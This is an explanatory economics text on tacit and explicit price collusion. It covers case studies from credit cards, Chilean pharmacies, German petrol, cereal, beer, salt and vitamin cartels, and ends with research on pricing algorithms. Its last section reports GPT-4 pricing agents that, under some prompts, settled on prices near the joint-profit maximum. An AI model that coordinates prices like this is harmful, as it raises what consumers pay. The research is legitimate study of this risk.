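BP needed more than three years to establish its rules, but a law can give firms a price to coordinate on immediately. During the 1980s, most US credit card issuers faced a state limit on the interest rate they could charge. The working paper *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion* reports that well over half of the issuers in its data charged exactly the maximum.

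A bank that charges the ceiling isn't necessarily colluding, because its costs may be high enough that it would charge more if the law allowed it. In *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, Knittel and Stango (2003) used a statistical model to distinguish these banks from banks that would have charged less under competition but matched the ceiling anyway. They concluded that tacit collusion at nonbinding ceilings was common in the early 1980s but became harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as local markets merged into a national one.

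The working paper also estimated when banks were most likely to collude within a state. Collusion was more likely where the market was more concentrated or costs were higher. It was less likely where the ceiling was higher, and in periods of high demand.

Most of these patterns fit the theory of repeated games. As in the earlier examples, collusion is easier to sustain with fewer firms and at lower prices, which may be why fewer banks matched a high ceiling. When demand is unusually high, a firm gains more from undercutting today, relative to what a price war would cost it later.

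It is less clear whether the banks chose the ceiling because it stood out or because it was the most they could legally charge. Suppose two firms have unit costs of 2, demand is 10 − p, and both firms are patient enough to sustain any price up to the monopoly price of 6. If the law caps the price at 5, each firm earns 7.50 at the cap, more than at any lower price. The cap is both a focal point and the most profitable equilibrium the law allows. Only a ceiling above 6 would distinguish the two explanations. With a cap of 7, payoff dominance still predicts a price of 6, while firms that followed the focal point would charge 7 and earn less.

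Experimenters have looked for the focal-point effect without success. Engelmann and Normann's results in *Price ceilings as focal points* (2009) contradicted it. Engelmann and Müller suspected that the markets in earlier experiments had been too unfavourable to collusion, so for *Collusion through price ceilings* (2011) they designed markets that gave the effect the best possible chance. Collusion was still as unlikely with a ceiling as without one, and the one-shot equilibrium predicted prices fairly accurately. Engelmann and Müller suggest that economists may need to reinterpret the field studies.

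The experiments may have failed to find the effect because a ceiling gives firms a price to agree on but doesn't stop anyone from undercutting it. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, the best price was already obvious, but firms didn't keep to it until they could talk. Banks that had competed in the same state for many years may already have trusted each other enough to need only a price to agree on. Alternatively, Knittel and Stango's model may have underestimated some banks' costs and so missed that ceilings were holding their rates down. It is hard to choose between these explanations without records of how the banks set their rates.

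Petrol prices offer indirect evidence of the same kind. Lewis (2015), in *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations*, found that US stations charged more and changed their prices less often in places where more prices ended in odd digits, particularly 5 or 9, even after he controlled for other features of the market. Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* quotes a study of eight cities in eastern Canada between 1999 and 2007, which found that price ceilings were associated with higher petrol prices. The researchers said they could not confirm collusion without data on individual firms.

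### Raising prices one drug at a time

Much better evidence of how firms reached an agreement comes from Chile, where investigators obtained emails and testimony from the country's three large pharmacy chains. *Gradually Rebuilding a Relationship* (Alé Chilet, 2017) combines this material with the chains' daily sales. Cruz Verde had 512 stores, Fasa had 347 and Salcobrand had 295, and together they held about 92 percent of the market.

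In 2007 the chains sold many of their best-known prescription drugs at a loss to attract customers who would also buy other things. In July and August, Fasa tried to end this alone by raising prices 7 or 8 percent, but it lost sales and had to lower its prices again. Cruz Verde then ran advertisements comparing its prices with Fasa's, until a court stopped the campaign in November.

Salcobrand meanwhile had new owners, who recruited managers from the other chains. A former Cruz Verde board member testified that the new management presented itself as neutral, which helped end the hostility between the companies. In December, Salcobrand let the others know it was willing to raise its prices first.

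Salcobrand would raise a drug's price on a Monday or Tuesday, and the other two chains would have three or four days to follow. Neither had to act before seeing Salcobrand's new price, and Salcobrand risked losing customers only for a few days and on a few drugs. An expert report for the trial examined 162 increases and found that Salcobrand raised its price first in 92 percent of them. Over about four months, the chains raised the prices of more than 200 drugs in this way.

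This is a case of explicit collusion, and the only price history discussed here that includes proof of explicit contact. In January 2012, Chile's Competition Tribunal (TDLC) found that the chains had agreed to raise the prices of at least 206 drugs. According to the TDLC's *Decision No. 119* (2016), they communicated through drug manufacturers. A chain told a manufacturer when it would raise a price, the manufacturer informed the other two, and the chain waited for confirmation that they would follow. The tribunal fined Cruz Verde and Salcobrand about $19 million each, the most the law then allowed. Chile's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2012, according to the OECD's *Competition in the Healthcare Sector* (2025).

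Alé Chilet argues that the chains didn't raise all the prices at once, even though each week of delay cost them money, because they did not trust each other. A Fasa executive testified that her company feared Cruz Verde would keep its old prices and take Fasa's customers. Firms that are unsure of each other can start with the products on which being undercut would cost them least.

To find out whether the chains did this, he estimated how readily customers switched pharmacies for each kind of drug. By his estimates, a chain that alone raised its price 30 percent would lose about 8 percent of its sales of diabetes drugs within days, but about 26 percent of its sales of painkillers. The chains tended to start with drugs whose buyers were less likely to switch, and moved to riskier ones later. The evidence for this order is not very strong, because it is not statistically significant by the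 usual standard in his main estimates. The chains also checked each other's prices less intensively as the weeks passed.

Hao (2025), in *Equilibrium Transition from Loss-Leader Competition*, disputes this account. Using a different model of demand, Hao finds that the chains began with large markets where buyers were more sensitive to price, the opposite of what caution would suggest. Hao argues that the end of comparative advertising mattered more than trust. A customer attracted by cheap drugs had been worth 15,700 to 25,800 pesos (roughly $30 to $50) in profit on other goods. Hao estimates that this gain fell almost to zero after the advertising stopped, so selling drugs at a loss no longer made sense for any of the chains.

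If Hao is right, the worse equilibrium no longer existed, so the chains did not choose a better one over it. This explains why they wanted to stop selling at a loss, but not how high they raised prices or why they used manufacturers to arrange increases that each chain supposedly had its own reasons to make. The tribunal noted that coordination spared the chains the cost of ending the price war independently, which Fasa had already found could be high.

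Suppliers may play this role elsewhere. Hao cites a 2025 study by Chaves and Duarte, who found that wholesale distributors helped Brazilian fuel retailers coordinate.

Most of the drugs ended up at about their price before the price war, or higher. In Alé Chilet's data, total sales of a drug appear to have fallen by only about 0.2 percent for each 1 percent rise in its price in the weeks around an increase. When demand responds so little, firms that act together earn more by raising the price further, so the new prices were probably still below the joint-profit maximum. Buyers might respond more over a longer period, but many of these drugs treat chronic illnesses and have few substitutes.

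The chains may have stopped raising prices where they did because they could not trust each other to keep to higher ones. They raised prices less on drugs whose buyers switched pharmacies easily. Competition had presumably pushed those prices closest to cost, so they had the most room to rise, but cheating would also have been most profitable on those drugs. This pattern fits a highest sustainable price better than the joint-profit maximum.

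The investigation ended the coordinated increases, so it is unknown how far prices would have risen. Prices did not fall afterwards, even when prosecutors brought charges. The firms in Fonseca and Normann's laboratory experiments also kept most of their gains after they could no longer talk.

### A price guarantee and a rise at noon

German petrol retailers adopted a new pricing pattern within weeks. On 27 May 2015, Shell promised members of its loyalty club that they would pay no more than 2 cents a litre above the lowest price at a set of nearby stations. Cabral, Duerr and colleagues (2021), in *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion*, argue that this promise helped retailers raise prices together.

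Until 24 June, German stations had usually lowered their prices in steps from the morning until the early evening. At 12:01 pm that day, 150 of the 254 stations that the market leader Aral ran in the study region raised their prices by 3 cents. Within three hours, 168 of Shell's 189 stations had followed. Over the next few weeks, nearly all Aral and Shell stations began to raise prices by 3 cents at noon each day. Other branded stations joined them, usually at about 12:30, and unbranded ones came last. A station that raised its price at noon charged about 1 cent more on average for the rest of the day, but slightly less in the morning.

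Theories of price matching usually address whether the guarantees help firms keep prices high. Cabral and colleagues ask whether they also make it easier to raise prices. In their model, two firms take turns setting a price, and only the first offers a guarantee. Using numbers from one of their examples, suppose the price can be 4 or 5, half of all customers are loyal to one firm or the other, and half can claim the guarantee. Each firm earns 4 if both charge 4, and 5 if both charge 5. The table shows what happens when the first firm raises its price alone.

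| Profit while only the first firm charges 5 | Without the guarantee | With the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| First firm | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| Its rival, still charging 4 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

The guarantee halves what the first firm gives up by leading, from 1.50 to 0.75, because club members stay and pay 4. The rival therefore attracts fewer new customers by staying at 4, and earns no more than it would by following. Without the guarantee, the rival would earn 1 more by staying at 4 than by following.

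Shell's promise was weaker than the one in the model. If a Shell station raised its price 3 cents above its neighbour's, a club member got 1 cent back but still paid 2 cents more than next door. Cabral and colleagues cite Pollak's argument that a guarantee with such a markup can support collusion just as well, but the saving seems small for a driver deciding where to fill up.

To test their theory, Cabral and colleagues compared stations whose prices Shell promised to match with stations it had left out. They estimate that being covered by the promise raised a typical station's chance of a noon increase by about 71 percentage points. The difference was greater near Shell stations, where more drivers presumably belonged to the club. They found no such pattern for distance from an Aral station, which is what the theory predicts, because Aral offered no guarantee.

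However, Shell chose which stations to leave out, including some unbranded neighbours, and a statistical correction may not fully account for that choice. In the main estimates, distance from Shell makes almost no difference among the covered stations. The pattern comes from stations outside the promise, which were less likely to raise their prices if they were close to Shell. A cheap station next door to a Shell might keep its price low to win Shell's customers even without the promise.

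Stations also learned from their neighbours. A station was about 20 percentage points more likely to raise its price at noon if the nearest station had done so the day before. These stations copied price increases, whereas in the imitation models, firms charging more than the no-loss price copy price cuts. Stations could copy increases if enough others nearby had raised their prices for the higher price to look profitable.

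Cabral and colleagues present no evidence of contact between Aral and Shell and regard the collusion as tacit. Noon is an obvious time to choose. The amount may have had a practical basis, since 3 cents is the smallest whole-cent difference at which Shell's guarantee takes effect.

They do not test whether the retailers could have sustained a larger increase. They assume that cheating was not the main obstacle, because stations can respond to a price cut almost immediately. Shell tried to introduce two further increases during the autumn holidays, at 11 am and 4 pm, but both failed. Its rivals may have found it more profitable to keep their prices down at those hours, or they may not have realised that Shell wanted them to follow.

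## How close real prices come to the firms' best equilibrium

Economists need to know firms' costs to measure how much further the firms could have raised their prices, but firms rarely publish their costs. Economists usually infer them by assuming how the firms compete and calculating which costs would have made the observed prices the most profitable.

### Working out costs from prices

Economists start by estimating demand, including how many buyers a product loses when its price rises and how many of them go to each rival. Suppose they find that each of two firms sells 10 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, as in the earlier linear example, but this time only the firms know their unit costs. Each firm charges 6 and sells 4 units.

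If one firm raises its price by 0.01, it earns 0.01 more on each of its 4 units, or 0.04 in total. It also sells 0.02 fewer units and loses the margin (price minus unit cost) on them. In the one-shot equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so the margin must be 2 and the unit cost 4.

Firms that maximise joint profit make a different calculation, because half of the lost sales go to the rival. Together they lose the margin on only 0.01 units, so the margin must be 4 and the unit cost 2. Partial coordination falls between the two. If each firm gives its rival's profit a weight w relative to its own, the condition is

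margin = sales ÷ (2 − w).

| Assumed conduct | Margin | Implied unit cost | Margin as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot price competition (w = 0) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 33% |
| Partial coordination (w = 0.5) | 2.67 | 3.33 | 44% |
| Joint-profit maximisation (w = 1) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 67% |

A price of 6 fits all three kinds of conduct, so economists need information about costs to choose between them. If the firms' accounts put unit cost near 4, the firms are probably competing. If it is near 2, they are pricing like a monopolist.

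Ownership matters too. A single company that owned both products would choose a margin of 4 without colluding with anyone.

### High margins without collusion

*Measuring Market Power in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (Nevo, 2001) applied this method to US breakfast cereal, which economists had long treated as a classic case of nearly collusive pricing. Kellogg, General Mills and Post sold more than 70 percent of all cereal, and in the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission had accused them of running a "shared monopoly". Nevo estimated demand for 25 brands from their prices and sales in up to 65 cities over 20 quarters. He then calculated the typical margin under three assumptions about who sets prices.

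| Who sets prices | Predicted margin, as a share of retail price | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A separate firm for each brand | 35.8% | 24.4% to 46.4% |
| Each company for all its own brands | 42.2% | 29.1% to 55.8% |
| All companies jointly | 72.6% | 62.2% to 97.2% |

An accounting estimate put the actual margin at about 46 percent, close to the prediction for firms that compete on price. Census figures on production costs suggest that the margin was at most about 52 percent of the retail price. Both figures are well below the margin that full collusion would produce.

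Most of the margin therefore came from buyers' attachment to particular brands. Owning several brands added about six percentage points to the margin, because a customer who switches from Corn Flakes to Frosted Flakes still buys from Kellogg. The accounting estimate is about an eighth of the way from the one-shot margin to the fully collusive one.

Nevo points out that his results rule out only full collusion. Two companies might still have coordinated, or several might have coordinated on a few similar products.

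The conclusion also depends on how he modelled demand. A simple logit formula assumes that customers who leave a brand spread across the alternatives in proportion to their market shares. With that formula, the predicted margin under full collusion was only 54 percent, and he could not reject full collusion. His fuller model allowed people who gave up Lucky Charms, a children's cereal, to switch mainly to other children's cereals. Collusion raises margins more when the colluding firms' brands compete more closely, so the fuller model separates competition from collusion more clearly.

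### A markup that one brewer proposes

US brewers seem to have moved further from one-shot pricing. In 2013, the Department of Justice sued to stop Anheuser-Busch InBev (ABI), the maker of Budweiser, from buying Grupo Modelo. The department said that ABI announced price increases each year in late summer and that its main rival, MillerCoors, largely followed. ABI wrote in an internal plan that pricing should be "Simple – so competitors can understand the plan".

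*Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers* (Miller, Sheu and Weinberg, 2021) models this routine. Each year ABI proposes an extra markup on top of the one-shot equilibrium prices in each of 37 regions. Miller and Coors, which merged their US businesses in June 2008, add the same markup as long as none of the brewers would gain by undercutting. If any of them undercuts, all return to one-shot pricing. The importers Modelo and Heineken stay outside the arrangement and set prices to maximize their short-run profit.

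| | 2007 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra markup on a 12-pack | $1.20 | $1.80 |
| Industry profit above the one-shot level | 17% | 22% |
| Buyers' loss for each extra dollar of profit | $1.62 | $1.84 |
| Brewer whose temptation to undercut limits the markup | Coors | MillerCoors |

A 12-pack of Bud Light cost about $10, so the extra markup was a noticeable part of the price. The markup could not go higher in 2007 because Coors, the smallest of the three domestic brewers, had the most to gain from undercutting. Following ABI raised Coors's profit 25 percent above the one-shot level, but undercutting, while it lasted, would have raised it 35 percent.

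MillerCoors earned an estimated $42.8 million in 2010 by following ABI in the supermarkets studied. It would have earned $45.4 million in a year of undercutting and $35.2 million in a year of one-shot pricing. The critical discount factor is (45.4 − 42.8) ÷ (45.4 − 35.2), or about 0.26. For a firm with that discount factor, any higher markup would have made undercutting worthwhile.

The brewers' markups were still well below the level that would have maximized their joint profit. Miller and colleagues calculated that the profits of ABI, Miller and Coors would keep rising even at one and a half times the actual markup. Their joint profit would therefore have peaked at an average markup above $1.80 in 2007 and above $2.70 in 2010, if nobody had undercut it.

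The value of 0.26 is based on price changes after the 2008 merger. ABI took no part in the merger, yet its prices rose abruptly afterwards by about as much as MillerCoors's, while import prices continued on their earlier trend. One-shot competition would explain this only if ABI's costs had risen by about 66 cents a 12-pack relative to the importers' costs. Miller and colleagues knew of no reason for such a rise, so they chose the value at which the price changes imply no such rise. Values from 0.20 to 0.30 also fit the data and imply a 2010 markup between $1.27 and $2.22.

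In the model, the merger accounts for 51 cents of the 60-cent rise in the markup. It replaced Coors, the brewer most tempted to undercut, with a larger firm whose incentives were closer to ABI's.

### Salt makers with published costs

A government inquiry published cost figures for the British salt industry, so economists did not have to infer them. *Collusive Equilibrium in the Great Salt Duopoly* (Rees, 1993) used these figures to study the two producers that supplied about 97 percent of the market, British Salt and Weston Point, a works owned by the chemicals company ICI.

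The two firms changed their list prices 17 times between January 1974 and January 1984, each time by the same or nearly the same amount. Whichever firm moved first usually gave the other about a month's notice. In 1984 British Salt earned a 53 percent return on its capital and Weston Point 24 percent, while large British companies averaged between 9 and 13 percent in those years.

Both firms had a lot of unused capacity. One-shot models of price competition with limited capacity predict that such firms will almost never charge the same price, so Rees rejected these models. He then asked whether the threat of a price war could have sustained the prices the firms charged. In his example, if either firm undercuts, both sell for three quarters of a year at a price that leaves Weston Point, the higher-cost firm, with no profit. The figures for 1984 are as follows.

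| | British Salt | Weston Point |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from undercutting for one quarter | £1.63 million | £3.63 million |
| Loss from the price war that follows | £6.04 million | £3.65 million |

Weston Point's loss barely exceeds its gain, but this does not show that the price was as high as the firms could sustain, because Rees deliberately used a high interest rate of 10 percent a quarter, or 46 percent a year, which makes future losses count for less. At 10 percent a year, the same price war would cost Weston Point about £4.2 million, and a longer one would cost it more. Fear of undercutting therefore probably did not keep the price from rising. Imports may have, since Rees suggests that they limited what the two firms could charge. He tested only whether the actual price was sustainable, not whether a higher one was.

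The firms did not maximise their joint profit, because they divided production inefficiently. Making and distributing the salt cost them £21.0 million in 1984, but would have cost £18.1 million if British Salt had closed and Weston Point had supplied everyone. British Salt would have agreed to close only if its rival had paid it to, and such a payment would have been clear evidence of collusion.

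Therefore, unless the firms could pay each other, they did not both prefer the joint-profit maximum, so their failure to reach it is not evidence against payoff dominance.

### Cartels that reached the monopoly price

Firms that could talk and divide up the market got closer to the joint-profit maximum. In the 1990s the Swiss drug company Roche organised cartels with other manufacturers in 16 vitamin markets. The members agreed on how many tonnes each would sell and met every three months to check one another's reported sales against trade statistics.

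Igami and Sugaya (2021), in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, estimated demand and costs for vitamin C from the years without a cartel, then calculated the price a monopolist would have charged during the cartel. The actual price was far below the monopoly price when the cartel began in January 1991 but had reached it by the spring of 1993. The firms took turns announcing small increases so that the increases would look natural, and long contracts delayed the effect on average prices.

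Igami and Sugaya's calculation did not force the monopoly price to match the actual price. However, they tried three ways of modelling the output of Chinese producers outside the cartel, and chose their main version partly because it fitted the actual price best. The other two gave a somewhat higher monopoly price.

In their model, firms also choose quantities instead of prices. They judged that price competition between two to four sellers of identical vitamins would have produced much smaller margins than the firms earned even without a cartel. The vitamin cartels therefore provide evidence about how firms choose among equilibria in general, but only indirect evidence about Bertrand competition.

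The vitamin C cartel collapsed in August 1995, after Chinese output had grown rapidly and demand had slowed. Igami and Sugaya estimate that at about this time, breaking the agreement became more profitable for Roche than keeping it. According to *Collusion Course*, Stanford Graduate School of Business' summary of their research, the cartel might have survived if just one of these changes had occurred.

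The cartels in vitamin A, vitamin E and beta carotene lasted until the authorities prosecuted them in 1999. Their members had more than enough incentive to keep to the agreements throughout, and prices followed a similar path towards the monopoly level. These markets fit payoff dominance well, since the firms could sustain the most profitable price and apparently reached it. But they used regular meetings, quotas and shared sales figures to get there.

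The end of the vitamin C cartel fits payoff dominance less well. Firms that can no longer sustain a high price can often still sustain a lower one, so payoff dominance predicts that a weakened cartel will lower its price and keep colluding.

Igami and Sugaya's model doesn't allow for this, because its firms either maximise their joint profit or return to full competition. The actual members may have been unable to agree on new terms. The Japanese firm Takeda had accepted a smaller quota after the European members threatened to leave. Roche later warned Takeda that BASF and Merck would abandon the scheme if anyone mentioned cutting their quotas.

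The timing of the collapse also depends on an assumption about the firms' patience. Igami and Sugaya set the annual discount factor at 0.8 rather than estimating it. Their model predicts that the vitamin C cartel would have been unstable almost from the start with a lower value and could have been stable throughout with a higher one.

### A poor equilibrium or a binding limit

Firms may charge less than the price that maximizes their joint profit because they can't sustain a higher price, or because they have settled on a less profitable equilibrium than they could have. Data on prices and costs alone usually aren't enough to tell which.

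Suppose both firms in the linear example have no production costs and charge 4.25. The one-shot price is 3.33 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 5, so the profit-gain index is 0.80. If the firms' discount factor is 0.3, 4.25 is the highest price they can sustain, and payoff dominance predicts it exactly. If their discount factor is 0.9, they could sustain 5, so payoff dominance wrongly predicts 5. An economist would see the same prices, sales and costs in both cases.

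The data can therefore contradict payoff dominance only if there is a separate estimate of what the firms could sustain. The beer study doesn't provide one. Miller and colleagues assume that ABI proposes the markup that earns it the most without giving the brewers a reason to undercut. If ABI had cautiously settled for less, they would have attributed the low markup to a lower discount factor. The study measures how much the brewers gained if ABI followed this rule, but it can't test whether ABI did.

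Miller and colleagues note that ABI's best markup might not produce a Pareto-optimal outcome for the brewers, because ABI looks after its own interests and can't legally compensate the others. Aumann's objection to promises also applies, since ABI would want its rivals to accept the markup even if ABI planned to undercut them.

The estimate of 0.26 looks low for large companies, whose managers presumably value next year's profit at much more than 26 cents on the dollar. Miller and colleagues explain that the figure combines patience with how long a firm could undercut its rivals before they responded and how long the punishment would last. With an annual discount factor of 0.9 and a 90 percent chance each year that the market will continue, two years of undercutting followed by one year of punishment would give a combined figure of 0.27. One year of undercutting followed by five years of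 punishment would give 0.74, and the brewers could have sustained a higher markup. No brewer undercuts in the model's equilibrium, so the length of either period can't be inferred from the data.

ABI might also have kept the markup down because it was unsure how much its rivals would tolerate and wanted to avoid starting a price war by accident, or because it feared an antitrust case. Miller and colleagues calculate that if the combined figure were 0.45, a worry equivalent to about 8 percent of MillerCoors's profit would explain the same prices. ABI's doubt about its rivals would be a form of strategic uncertainty, the main reason theorists give for doubting payoff dominance. The estimates are therefore consistent with the brewers either reaching their best sustainable price or stopping short of it because they were unsure of each other.

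In Harrington's (2011) theoretical model of price leadership, every firm knows that the others will at least match a price increase, but the firms have no shared understanding of who should lead or what price to aim for. Prices settle below those in the best collusive equilibrium, although the firms could sustain a higher price if they understood each other fully.

One-shot prices are harder to explain by impatience, because the firms in the linear example can charge about 9 percent more even with a discount factor of 0.1. The big cereal companies had faced one another for decades, so if they charged one-shot prices, they probably passed up a better equilibrium. But Nevo's confidence intervals are too wide to be sure that they charged one-shot prices. An extra markup similar to the brewers' in 2007, which was about 12 percent of the price, could have gone undetected.

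Changes over time can provide better evidence. If the temptation to undercut limits the price, weakening that temptation should raise the price even when costs stay the same. The increase in beer prices after the 2008 merger fits this prediction, but the merger also left ABI with one large domestic rival to predict instead of two, so less uncertainty could have had the same effect. The long rise in Perth's petrol margins is clearer evidence that firms had been charging less than they could sustain, because no comparable market change accompanied it.

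## Pricing algorithms and language models in price games

Firms increasingly let software set their prices. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Researchers can examine pricing software more closely than managers. In a simulated market, they know every firm's costs, can repeat the same game a thousand times and can often see how a program would respond to any price its rival might charge. They can then check whether the firms reached their best equilibrium and whether the threat of low prices keeps the price up.

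### How Q-learning chooses a price

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, starting with no information about demand or its rival. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell contains an estimate of the current and future profit from charging that price in that situation. In every period, the program takes three steps.

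1. It finds the row for the current situation, which in Calvano and colleagues' main market is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random to gather information.
3. It observes its profit and the new situation, then revises the estimate for the price it has just charged:

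new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the new row).

The learning rate α is the weight given to the latest experience, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 6.00. If the firm earns 0.32 and the highest estimate in the new row is 6.20, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03.

Calvano and colleagues let each firm choose among 15 prices, so each firm's table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. At the study's main settings, the programs always chose prices at random at first, but did so only about 2 percent of the time after a million periods.

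### Where the algorithms settle

The two firms in the main market had unit costs of 1 and sold differentiated products with logit demand. At prices p₁ and p₂, the first firm sold

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

The 1 at the end represents the option of buying neither product. The 0.25 measures how different the products are, and a smaller value would make buyers switch more easily.

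In the one-shot equilibrium, both firms charge 1.47 and earn 0.223. At the joint-profit maximum, they charge 1.92 and earn 0.337. The discount factor was 0.95, well above the roughly 0.40 that firms need to sustain the joint-profit maximum by threatening to return to one-shot prices forever. Payoff dominance, applied to the repeated game, therefore predicts a price of 1.92 and a profit-gain index of 1.

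The algorithms reached an index between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on their settings, and 0.85 at the main settings. In about half the sessions at the main settings, each algorithm responded optimally to the other, and the index in these sessions was also 0.85. The algorithms often found an equilibrium of the repeated game, but usually not the most profitable one. When both firms ended on the same price, that price ranged from 1.62 to 1.97. The most common was 1.78, in 19 percent of these cases, while only 5 percent ended at 1.93, the available price closest to the joint-profit maximum.

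The index understates how far the price falls short of the joint-profit maximum. If both firms charge 1.78, the price is about two thirds of the way from the one-shot equilibrium to that maximum, but the index is already 0.87. Raising the price further would add little to the firms' profits, so a program that learns from its profits has only a weak signal to follow.

Q-learning does not compare one equilibrium with another, and the starting conditions affected the final prices. Adding very low prices to the list of available prices reduced the index, although the programs never settled on them. Setting all the initial estimates very high and removing random choice led to almost perfect collusion, because each price at first earned less than its estimate and the programs went on to try the rest.

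Payoff dominance also mispredicts how the programs respond to impatience. If they always found the highest sustainable price, the index would stay at 1 until the discount factor fell to about 0.40. Instead, the index began to fall while the discount factor was still well above 0.40, and it was 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35.

With three firms the index was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56. Groups of people in laboratory experiments usually lose more of their extra profit as they grow than the algorithms did. The algorithms' index fell partly because learning became harder, as the table grows to about 50,000 cells with three firms and more than 750,000 with four. When Calvano and colleagues let three firms experiment more, the index rose to nearly 0.75.

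Cutting one firm's unit cost to a quarter of the other's reduced the index to 0.71, and the higher-cost firm gained proportionally more from the high prices. The lower index doesn't necessarily mean the firms failed to find the best equilibrium. As with the British salt makers, maximising joint profit can leave the higher-cost firm worse off unless its rival pays it.

### What follows a price cut

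To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one period and let the other respond. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

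This punishment is much milder than the permanent price war of the textbook model. The lowest prices stay above the one-shot equilibrium, and the programs always learn to raise prices again afterward. A program that never did so would soon end up in a permanent price war, because its rival occasionally cuts its price at random while learning.

*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) suggests that the programs may simply be returning to their usual price after a disturbance, rather than punishing a price cut. But Calvano and colleagues found that after a small forced cut, both programs reduced their prices further before raising them again. This is difficult to explain as a simple return, because a program doing only that would have started raising its price at once. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish a cut, also earned little more than the one-shot profit.

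### High prices without any threat

Other algorithms have reached high prices even though the threat of retaliation could not deter them, because they gave no weight to future profits. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) studied such programs in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*. Under asynchronous updating, a program revises its estimate only for the price it charged, as in Q-learning. Under synchronous updating, it also works out what it would have earned at every other price. Synchronous programs charged competitive prices, while asynchronous ones could end up close to the monopoly price.

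This can happen in the earlier example, where two firms can charge only 5 or 6. Each earns 7.50 if both charge 5 and 8 if both charge 6, but a firm that undercuts earns 15. An asynchronous program that has tried 5 only while its rival also charged 5 has recorded a profit of 7.50 for that price. When both firms move to 6 and earn 8, it stays there because 8 is more than 7.50. A synchronous program would calculate that 5 now earns 15 and would undercut.

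The price of 6 lasts only because neither program has learned that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that economists call such collusion spurious. If either firm could profit by changing its price, the pair of prices is not an equilibrium, so payoff dominance cannot explain why the firms charge them.

More experimentation should expose the mistake. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning programs do not collude if they keep experimenting enough. But *Learning to Charge More* also proves that, under certain conditions, prices above the competitive level can persist with any number of firms when experimentation is limited. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes another mechanism, "spontaneous coupling", in which the programs' behavior becomes synchronized.

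In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), Asker and colleagues also found that building simple economic reasoning into the asynchronous programs changed their prices markedly. Whether two firms in the same market charge competitive or near-monopoly prices may therefore depend on a technical choice that a programmer made without thinking about collusion.

### Slow learning and a shared design

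At mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 periods before their strategies stopped changing, or about eight years if firms set a new price every five minutes. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel concluded that these results gave no immediate reason for alarm. The journal version argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective.

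With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, profits after the first hundred periods make up less than 1 percent of the total value. A firm that valued profits this way would care almost entirely about what it earned while its program was still choosing prices at random. A firm that changed its price every five minutes would have a discount factor very close to 1, but Calvano and colleagues report that Q-learning works less well at such values.

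They reply that the programs start to earn extra profit long before they finish learning, and that firms could train them in advance. They tested how useful such training would be by giving trained programs new partners. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its earlier level. All the programs had the same design, but this was not enough for new partners to coordinate immediately, because each pair had learned to coordinate through its own history.

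A faster algorithm could weaken the objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studies more advanced programs than Calvano and colleagues did. In some runs, these programs took much less time to learn collusive prices that were best responses to each other. The paper also explains that random experimentation slows collusion because a rival that prices at random doesn't punish price cuts. A program therefore can't learn to avoid price cuts until its rival has mostly stopped experimenting.

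Den Boer and colleagues' other main objection is that the simulations commit all the firms to the same algorithm, starting at the same time, whereas a firm in a real market could choose a different one. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a test that paired Q-learning with a faster program that uses a neural network instead of a table. The faster program exploited the slower one instead of colluding with it. The researchers may therefore have done some of the coordinating themselves by giving both firms the same program.

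### Language models that set prices

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid slow learning because they have already learned from vast amounts of text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of them in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Before each decision, each model received its costs, its recent sales and profits, both firms' recent prices and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. Fish and colleagues did not tell it the demand formula or that its rival was a computer.

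Their main experiment, which ended in January 2024, used GPT-4, an early OpenAI model. Every pair had instructions to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies, but the last lines came in two versions. The first warned the model not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second mentioned risky or aggressive experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both versions led to prices above the one-shot equilibrium, but prices were much lower with the second. With the first, profits came close to the joint maximum, and some prices exceeded the level that maximises joint profit.

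The extra sentence about undercutting gave the models no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked whether charging less than a competitor typically means selling more, the models always answered yes under either set of instructions.

The table gives average results for the last 50 periods. Profits are 100 times larger than in Calvano and colleagues' market because Fish and colleagues multiplied quantities by 100.

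| Firms' pricing | Average price | Average profit | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, told that undercutting sells more | 1.69 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, also told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
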